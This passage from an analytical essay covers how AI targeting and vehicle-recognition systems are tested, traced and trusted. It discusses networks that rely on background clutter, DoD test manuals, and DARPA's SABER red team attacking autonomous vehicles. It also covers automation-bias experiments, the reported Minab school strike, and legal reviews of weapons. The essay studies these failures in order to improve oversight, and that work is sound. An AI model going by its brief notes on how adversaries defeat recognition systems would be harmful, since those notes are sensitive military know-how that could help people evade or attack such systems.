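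Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight trained networks relied on that background. They divided each image into the target (T), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C), the radar engineer's word for everything else on the ground. They then hid regions in every combination, filled the gaps with faint noise and recorded v, the network's score for the correct vehicle. The clutter's contribution is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the score rises when the clutter becomes visible:

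φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Clutter contributed between 27 and 50 per cent of the score in each of the eight networks. The network with the 50 per cent share was also the most accurate, with 98.2 per cent of the test images correct. The vehicle itself contributed only 27 per cent of that network's score.

Li and colleagues traced part of the cause to brightness. Each type of vehicle had about the same contrast with the grass in the training images as in the test images, so networks could identify the type from this contrast. When they randomised the contrast, the clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) adds that cropping the images more tightly weakens the reliance on clutter without removing it.

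The noise in the gaps may have distorted the scores, as it can with heatmaps made by hiding part of an image. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by Mousa Shaya avoided this problem by training separate networks, each with the same part of the image blanked out in training and testing. Shaya also used the ATRNet-STAR collection, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that the networks named correctly.

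| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| (Pure guessing) | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the MSTAR result in the second row, Shaya blanked out everything except a 16-pixel-wide frame at the edge of the image, and the network still correctly identified the hidden vehicle in nearly three cases out of four. The first two columns show that the background contains enough information for a high score, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. The last column is better evidence of that reliance, because hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points in scenes the networks had not trained on, so the background had been contributing to their errors.

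This network had the advantages that the essay on the tank legend lists. It was first trained on photographs, and Shaya flipped and shifted the radar images. A second network, which other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored the same 99.1 per cent on MSTAR but reached 79.2 per cent from the background alone. A buyer who compared only their MSTAR accuracy would have missed this difference.

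For the change of scene, the network scored 96.8 per cent on held-back images from the training scenes but only 22.8 per cent on images in other scenes. A developer would have reported the higher figure in good faith.

These networks only name vehicles, but a planner trained end to end could develop the same flaw, because its training also keeps whatever lowers the loss. The flaw would be harder to catch in a planner. Shaya's check takes two extra training runs, which require little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large planning network. Testers who blank out the vehicle in a planner's video also have to decide what the right plan is for an empty road.

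### An Air Force test that went wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recognition program that failed in new conditions. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

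Simpson said the 90 per cent figure was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, though people often retell it as the Air Force's belief. He blamed "the wrong training data" rather than the algorithm. The 25 per cent score he described came from a test, although Military Times writes that the program scored it "in real conditions". Defense One calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The published account therefore can't show which of the three caused the drop in accuracy, and it doesn't give the number of trials.

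Shaya's experiments suggest that a change in the radar's downward angle could by itself lower accuracy a lot. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged 57 per cent when the test angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at a difference of 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

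Testers can measure the program's false confidence by collecting all the answers it gave with a confidence score of about 0.9 and counting how many are right. If the scores are accurate, about 90 in 100 will be. Testers have to repeat the check for each new sensor and angle, because scores that are accurate in one set of conditions may not be in another.

Shaya also found a case in which people watching the network would trust it too much. In one experiment, 30 types of vehicle had training images at the test angle, and ten other types had none within 45 degrees of it. The network identified the 30 correctly 69 per cent of the time, so it appeared fairly competent at that angle. It identified the other ten correctly only 9 per cent of the time, down from 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle, and mistook almost 90 per cent of their images for one of the 30. Shaya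 proposes a simple remedy. The radar's angle is always known, so ordinary code can calculate how far it is from the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle and call an analyst when the gap is large. An end-to-end planner names no candidates, so the code could check only whether the angle is unusual for the training data as a whole.

### Conditions of test and conditions of use

All the trial numbers above assume that the tests resemble use. If a mission falls under condition c with probability w_c, and the system fails at a rate of r_c in that condition, then

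P(failure in use) = Σ w_c · r_c

Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of missions in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog. Testers who fly only on clear days will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, however many flights they make. If one mission in five takes place in fog, the actual failure rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 per cent.

Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent overall and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. Human analysts reached 84 per cent overall. The detectors may have improved since then, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms.

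Testing every combination of conditions is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three kinds each of weather, terrain, sensor, viewing angle and camouflage make 243 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each would take a total of 72,657 trials without a failure. Developers of driverless cars can go out and collect more data, but Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, from many angles and in many conditions, are much harder to get.

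An opponent makes the formula even less useful. The climate determines how often fog occurs, but an enemy who learns that a certain kind of camouflage or decoy defeats the system will use it as often as possible. The weight w_c of the worst condition then rises towards 1, and an average over past missions no longer predicts future performance. SPIE's *Cluttered and complex*, an article by organisers of a conference on military AI, lists deceptive opponents and the shortage of real training data among the differences between military and commercial use. For a system that will face an enemy, the failure rate in the worst plausible condition is a better basis for a decision than the average.

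Simulation allows many more test runs than real flight does, but it tests a system only under the conditions the simulator includes. Bahnam and colleagues flew their fastest racing controller 100 times in simulation, and it succeeded 94 per cent of the time, about as often as the cautious ones. The simulator left out the errors in position estimates that caused some of the real crashes, so the simulated results did not show how much less reliable the faster controller was in real flight.

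There were too few real flights to correct the simulated figures. The controller that won the time trial completed five of seven flights, but a controller with a true success rate of 90 per cent would complete five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) addresses several of these problems. It governs operational tests, which establish whether a system works in the hands of its users under realistic conditions. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the network on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. The researchers in the tank story lacked a set like this fourth one, which must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data.

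The manual also entitles testers to the training data and the network's technical specifications, and tells them to seek access to the trained weights through the contract. They have to test the network as part of the whole system, together with its users, and plan tests for each model separately if the system has several. In a modular pipeline with a trained detector and a trained planner, testers therefore have to examine the detector separately. A single end-to-end network counts as one model, so the rule doesn't require separate tests of any step between the video and the plan.

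A larger gap is the manual's scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a network that copies recorded human decisions, but not one that learned the same task by trial and error in a simulator, as Helsing's Centaur did for air combat.

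The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the tests engineers run while a system is being developed. It says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and some of the models are opaque. Its remedies include involving testers from the start and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component's behaviour stays within set limits. It also leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later edition. The department followed it with a separate guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025.

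Involving testers early is difficult. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research don't suit Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Testers can't use a method that needs the weights or training data if they have neither, so the access clauses in the manual matter.

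DARPA's SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, deals with deliberate attacks on AI. The programme page, *SABER*, says that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers have fooled networks many times, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the network. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, will attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in field exercises over 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should run until at least mid-2027.

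Two details make SABER more informative than a laboratory test. First, the ground vehicle carries colour cameras and laser ranging, the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, and the red team has to consider all of these sensors. Second, the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Comparing the results should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. This was the main doubt about the experiments on artificial commanders, because the attacker had the network's weights.

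### Tests that separate steps allow

Testing a modular pipeline piece by piece often takes more trials than testing the system as a whole. Suppose a plan goes wrong if any one of three steps fails. To show that the total failure rate is under 1 per cent, testers can show that each step fails less than a third of a per cent of the time. At the same overall confidence, this takes 1,227 failure-free trials of each step, or 3,681 in total, compared with 299 for the whole system. The large savings that Mobileye's researchers calculated for driving apply where harm occurs only if several parts fail together.

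Having separate steps changes how much effort a trial takes and how much testers learn from it. A detector can process 1,227 recorded images in minutes, whereas 299 intercepts at HAVE HEAT's rate would take 89 flights.

| Test | Modular pipeline | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded data | Score boxes, tracks and labels against the truth | Score the plan, if experts agree on the right one |
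| Introduce an error on purpose | Give the planner a track that is 200 metres off | Alter the video so that the vehicle appears 200 metres away |
| Look for a shortcut | Blank out the vehicle and see whether the label survives | Blank out the vehicle and see whether the plan survives, possibly for a good reason |
| Investigate a failure | Find the first wrong result | Vary the input until the failure goes away |
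| Retest after a repair | The repaired step in full, then the whole system | The whole system in full |

The second row matters most for rare events. Testers of a pipeline can give the planner thousands of bad tracks, including some that the real tracker would produce only once a year, and measure how large an error the planner can handle. Testers of an end-to-end network have to produce realistic raw sensor data for every such case, and a flaw in the artificial video may itself change the output.

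Testing modules separately can also make a pipeline look more reliable than it is. A tracker that performs well on perfect bounding boxes may fail on the boxes the actual detector draws. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of modules and systems may not correspond directly to performance in operations. A pipeline therefore still needs trials of the complete system, and the figure of 299 applies to it as much as to an end-to-end network.

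## Why commanders distrust decisions they cannot trace

A test result is a rate, such as one failure in a hundred, but a commander has to decide about one recommendation at a time. Before acting on it, the commander and staff may question it, compare it with other information, consider whether the system tends to fail in similar cases, and change it. Afterwards they may have to explain the decision to their superiors. All of this is easier if they can trace the recommendation back to the evidence that produced it.

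### One recommendation from two systems

In the earlier example of the vehicle heading for the bridge, suppose a modular pipeline recommends holding the convoy for twenty minutes (the figures here are invented). The commander asks why, and the staff look up the results behind the plan. The vehicle is 6 kilometres from the bridge and driving at 36 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive in ten minutes, at about the same time as the convoy. The pipeline has labelled it "military truck", with a score of 0.7. The plan allows another ten minutes for the drone to see where the vehicle goes after the bridge.

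A patrol near the bridge then reports by radio that a gravel lorry from the local quarry uses this road every evening. The commander can compare the report with the detector's label. The staff also know that the detector often confuses lorries with military trucks at dusk, and it is dusk. An analyst changes the label to "civilian", and the planner now recommends that the convoy drive on. If headquarters later asks why the convoy didn't stop, the commander can point to the patrol's report and the corrected label, and headquarters can check both.

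Suppose instead that an end-to-end network receives the drone's video and returns only "hold for twenty minutes". When the patrol reports the lorry, the commander can't tell whether the report matters, because the network may have reacted to the vehicle, to two people on the riverbank or to a crack in the bridge. The convoy can go if the vehicle was the reason, but if it was the crack, the convoy should stay where it is regardless of who is driving the lorry.

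The commander's other tasks become harder too. The staff can look up how often the network has been wrong at dusk, if anyone has tested that, but they can't check whether it has mistaken this vehicle for something else. The commander can cut the delay to ten minutes, but nobody knows what the twenty minutes were for, so the shorter delay could put the convoy on the bridge at the same time as the vehicle. The commander can only tell headquarters that the system recommended the delay and is usually right. That is a reason to use the system, but it gives headquarters no information about the bridge to check.

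The staff could narrow down the reason for the network's decision by running it again on an edited video, if they have an engineer and the time. A pipeline whose planner is a trained network has part of the same problem, because the staff can't see how the planner weighed the track and the label.

### What officers and researchers have asked for

Svenmarck and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency argued in 2018 that the high risks of military use make transparency necessary, both to win decision-makers' trust and to analyse what could go wrong. They noted that users may want transparency for different purposes, such as learning a system's limits or getting more information about one recommendation. They also warned that it can be unclear whether a user's trust rests on the system's performance or just on how comfortable the user feels with its advice.

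They also did not think that simpler models would solve everything. A person can draw a decision tree on paper, but it can still be hard or impossible to interpret, even on toy problems. A pipeline's results are therefore useful to a commander only if they are simple enough to read.

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch without seeing the evidence. If a plan names its sensors, an officer can spot one that doesn't suit the weather, as in the Air Force's DASH experiments, but not if the output only ranks option A above option B.

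No system can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. If a staff can trace a recommendation back to an assumption about the enemy's intentions, the commander at least knows that the plan depends on a guess.

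CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such systems, train and test the operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record errors. These measures limit the damage opacity can cause, but they don't make a system less opaque, and a force could take all of them with a system that gives no reasons.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a decision that depends on information the system may never receive. Intelligence has located an enemy commander, and a strike on him would be lawful. But he is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and his death would almost certainly end the talks. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser answers "could we?" and a policy adviser answers "should we?". The policy adviser therefore has to know whether the system's recommendation takes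 the talks into account. The adviser can find that out from a list of the system's inputs, which an end-to-end system can also have.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, also reports an October 2023 experiment with serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint survey, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to see which affect people's answers. The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if people kept some control and if there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An officer can know all these things about a system without tracing any of its decisions.

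The result doesn't show that officers are indifferent to reasons. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, so he was asking about performance. The survey also measured what officers said about imaginary systems. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power.

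### Relying too much and too little

Distrust is useful only if it falls on the wrong recommendations. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine automation bias, and the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine algorithm aversion. Both can be expensive. Suppose a system recommends strikes and a share e of its recommendations is wrong. A reviewer overrules a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. The share of cases that end in a wrong decision is then

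e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If e is 5 per cent, d is 60 per cent and f is 5 per cent, this comes to 2 + 4.75 = 6.75 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without the reviewer. The reviewer catches most of the mistakes but still makes the total worse, because there are far more right recommendations to overrule by accident. To reduce the number of errors, this reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

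The sum treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not. If striking the wrong target is ten times as bad as missing a valid one, the same reviewer cuts the total harm by half. Review is therefore most useful where a mistaken strike would do far more harm than a missed one. However the errors are weighted, review works better the larger d is compared with f. A reviewer who has neither the evidence nor any other information can only overrule on a hunch, so d and f will be about equal, meaning that review stops about the same proportion of good strikes as bad ones.

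Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a simple military task to measure how much people rely on advice from an AI or a human. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

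Participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice most often, 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI and 16 per cent for those who knew most. These rates cover good advice as well as bad, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because in practice they got only 2.65 answers out of five right on average, hardly better than guessing.

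For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the right answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

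| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77 | 52 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all trials counted | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of trials with wrong advice (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views on AI) | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, out of all trials counted | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Changed their answer when the adviser had had "extensive testing" | 8.5 | 11.7 |
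| Changed their answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6 | 11.4 |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the adjustment. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explains the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers, and the public gained three years of experience with chatbots between the two surveys. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

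The paper also counts the 44 and 45 per cent as algorithm aversion and concludes that the cadets were as reluctant as the civilians to take good advice. This is doubtful because the count seems to include cases in which correct advice confirmed a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counted 516, so it can't have removed the trials in which the advice and the first answer agreed. Kahn and colleagues do caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

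As the last two rows show, the cadets followed an adviser nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested. They were responding to a label, because the "tested" advisers were designed to be wrong just as often as the others. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in service such a label helps only if the tests behind it were good.

Real reliability can also make operators less likely to catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operators catch 80 per cent of the errors, so that 2 per cent of cases go wrong. If its makers reduce the error rate to 2 per cent, but the operators become so used to right answers that they catch only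 10 per cent of the errors, 1.8 per cent of cases still go wrong, almost as many as before, even though the machine makes only a fifth as many errors.

Neither aircraft experiment gave participants reasons for the advice, so neither shows whether reasons would have helped. The evidence on that is mixed. In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, explanations improved performance only when users needed help with the task. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best remedy for automation bias is to make users engage with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET adds that language models can make up justifications and so lead users to accept wrong recommendations.

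Reasons a commander can check are more likely to improve a decision than a fluent paragraph about why a delay is prudent, which may only make the commander more confident.

### When there is little time to ask

Independent checks take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armed forces want these systems. In 2019 Kevin McEnery, who helped direct the US Army's work on new combat vehicles, said a brigade or division needed 96 hours to synchronise a targeting cycle using simple map displays. He hoped AI would cut this to 96 seconds, according to Defense One's *The US Army Wants to Reinvent Tank Warfare with AI*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022 a team of 20 using Maven Smart System could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the number of targets stays the same, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many, and far fewer people could notice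 a mistake.

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is the best-known reported case of hurried review. Lavender searches large databases of suspected combatants and proposes people as targets. The Israeli outlet +972 reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, and Arab News describes the reported human checks as "cursory". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's results to the confidence levels that commanders were prepared to accept.

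These accounts suggest different remedies. If reviewers had only 20 seconds, they needed more time, because nobody can trace a name to a phone record or camera image that quickly, however well the system stores its evidence. If commanders accepted low confidence levels, they had already chosen to let more wrong names onto the list, and slower review would have caught only some of them. Neither account shows that Lavender is an end-to-end network working from raw sensor data.

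In the war with Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reports this claim along with experts' doubts that AI was accurate enough for targeting in a major war. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision. But this is the average interval between strikes, and reviewing each target may have taken much longer. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target, and planners could have examined many of the targets before the war began.

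On the first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Defense One (2026) gives a total of 175. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously blamed a series of smaller, preventable failures, including old intelligence, rushed planning and too much reliance on AI.

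The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that the analyst's notes went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

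Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They had used it to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the Minab site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir, which makes Maven, as saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. The company has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

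These accounts seem to come from one Bloomberg report, so they count as a single source. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and the United States has not officially disclosed whether AI played a part in the strike. The reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself, and Maven's steps are separate, so this was not the failure of an end-to-end network.

If the officials are right, people could have traced the recommendation in the Minab case but did not. They took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Psychologists call this an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure it because the cadets could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

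The case also provides an argument for end-to-end learning. The 2019 observation was lost between two databases, and a network working directly from recent images might have responded to the playground, but only if it had learned in training that playgrounds were relevant. If it had recommended the strike anyway, investigators would have found no outdated entry to correct. Palantir's new tools likewise depend on the underlying intelligence being in a form that software can examine piece by piece.

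### How far the distrust is justified

Officers and engineers who favour these systems reply that people are opaque too. Lieutenant Colonel Jay Wisham, who helped lead an Army project on AI for tank warfare, told Defense One in 2019 that "most humans are not as explainable as we like to think". He said soldiers quickly come to trust a tool that works. Large staffs with careful procedures also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

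A decision can be traceable and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos could name every piece of evidence behind his order, but all of it was misleading. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, since soldiers who have heard that an enemy is near are quicker to see one.

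Ramos concludes that AI should help by pointing out contradictions but should not make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. His experience supports using a machine to look for contradictions, but it is weaker evidence for leaving the decision to people, because the judgement that failed that day was human. Ramos then told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a network could not have done.

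People can also answer questions afterwards. War on the Rocks gives the example of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. An armed force can train its analysts not to make the same assumption again. Engineers can run a network again on the same recording with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. They need the stored input to do so, and the result may still not give them a reason that a commander can use. The comparison with people is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands complete insight into a network, but it does little to justify a system that leaves no usable record.

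Commanders already depend on equipment whose workings they can't trace, such as the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems. War on the Rocks points out that automated air defences act only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Much other equipment is easy to check without knowing how it works. Few officers could follow the calculations in a satellite navigation receiver, but they can spot a large error by comparing the position it gives with a map and a visible landmark, such as a church tower.

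Even in air defence, crews have relied on automation both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' organisation had made the automatic settings the normal ones. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, whose case studies cover Army and Navy air defence, Tesla's Autopilot and airliners, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and shot it down.

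An opaque system can still give its user something to reason with. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not trace how it had reached its conclusion. He did know that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, as Arab News recounts, and he refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. If the system had left out the missile count, an intermediate result he could read, and reported only "attack under way, retaliate", he would have had much less reason to doubt it.

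The remaining reply is that reliability matters more than reasons. An engineering director at Uber's self-driving unit said at the same 2019 event, "You trust something because it works, not because you understand it." He recommended running a great many tests and analysing the results statistically. This is convincing for a missile-evasion manoeuvre, because the situation recurs in similar form, testers can see at once whether the manoeuvre worked, and no pilot has time to read an explanation. Wisham, who also expected trust to come from experience, said that for big decision aids "that will be much harder". A brigade rarely faces the same situation twice, and the enemy adapts to its plan.

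Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 99.5 per cent of them are valid. The commander knows that about five are wrong, but not which five. To find them, someone has to compare each target with the evidence for it. At half an hour per target, that takes 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 people. If the system can't show its evidence, those people have to build the case for each target from the images themselves.

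## Approving use and accounting for the result

If five of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and one of the five is a clinic, responsibility extends beyond the commander. International law and national rules attach duties to approving the system before it is used, approving the attack, and accounting for the dead. The main treaty rules date from 1977, and an end-to-end network makes most of these duties harder to carry out.

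### Before use: the legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies first. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". For a weapon with a trained network, the reviewer mainly has to establish whether a force can direct it at military targets and whether the force can keep its effects within limits. Both answers depend on where and when the force uses it.

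In a modular pipeline, the reviewer can look up how often the recogniser mistakes buses for military trucks, and rule out its use where buses run. For an end-to-end network, the reviewer has only the rate of bad final decisions in the conditions that someone tested. But an engineer can still read the reward function, the training data and the contents of the simulator. If no civilians appear in any of them, the reviewer knows without examining the network itself that nothing in its training taught it to treat civilians differently.

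The approval also has to identify what it covers. In the formula u = s(π(p(o))), the reviewer has approved one version of the preprocessing p, one set of weights in π and one version of the final check s. Engineers can record these with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes even one weight, the newly calculated code will no longer match the recorded one.

States disagree about how far the duty extends. The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Türkiye, also not a party, said at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 that it will conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, according to an automatic UN transcript. It added that nothing in the Geneva text should require states to share source code or training data. A state's own reviewers can demand both from a domestic manufacturer,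 but a country that imports the weapon may have to review it without them.

### What national rules mean by "understandable"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

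Two of the directive's requirements concern understanding. The controls and displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The Pentagon's principle of traceability, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, calls for personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". An end-to-end network can meet both requirements even if nobody can establish why it selected a particular target. Its display can show clearly that the weapon is armed and has selected a target, and its developers can document every recording they used in training. "Traceable" here means that people can trace how the system was developed, not how it reached a particular output.

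The requirement of appropriate judgement seems to have remained in force so far in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes it in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the two armed services committees of Congress in June. The group objects that federal law does not clearly prevent an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The directive is only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

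The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive in place but changed the priorities of the people who apply it. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that don't quite do what their users intend. It also requires officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. A programme manager who wants three more months to document the training data can still cite the traceability principle, but has to argue against the department's stated preference for speed.

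The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, goes further in one respect. It requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs". If a network returns only "hold for twenty minutes", a reviewer could fairly argue that nobody understands the output. The ministry could reply that knowing the error rate is enough, because the directive requires only appropriate understanding.

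This reply works only if the ministry knows the error rate. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans for autonomous targeting, and criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, a force can measure a system's errors in tests but not in use.

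### During use: precautions and limits

Article 57 of the same protocol requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

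Staff need evidence they can check against other information to verify a target, and an estimate of civilian harm to judge proportionality. A network trained only on its final output doesn't supply that estimate. The duty to cancel an attack requires someone who can notice that a school bus has pulled up beside the target, and a way to stop the weapon. A network may respond to the bus by itself, but a commander can't rely on that unless testers have checked how it responds to buses.

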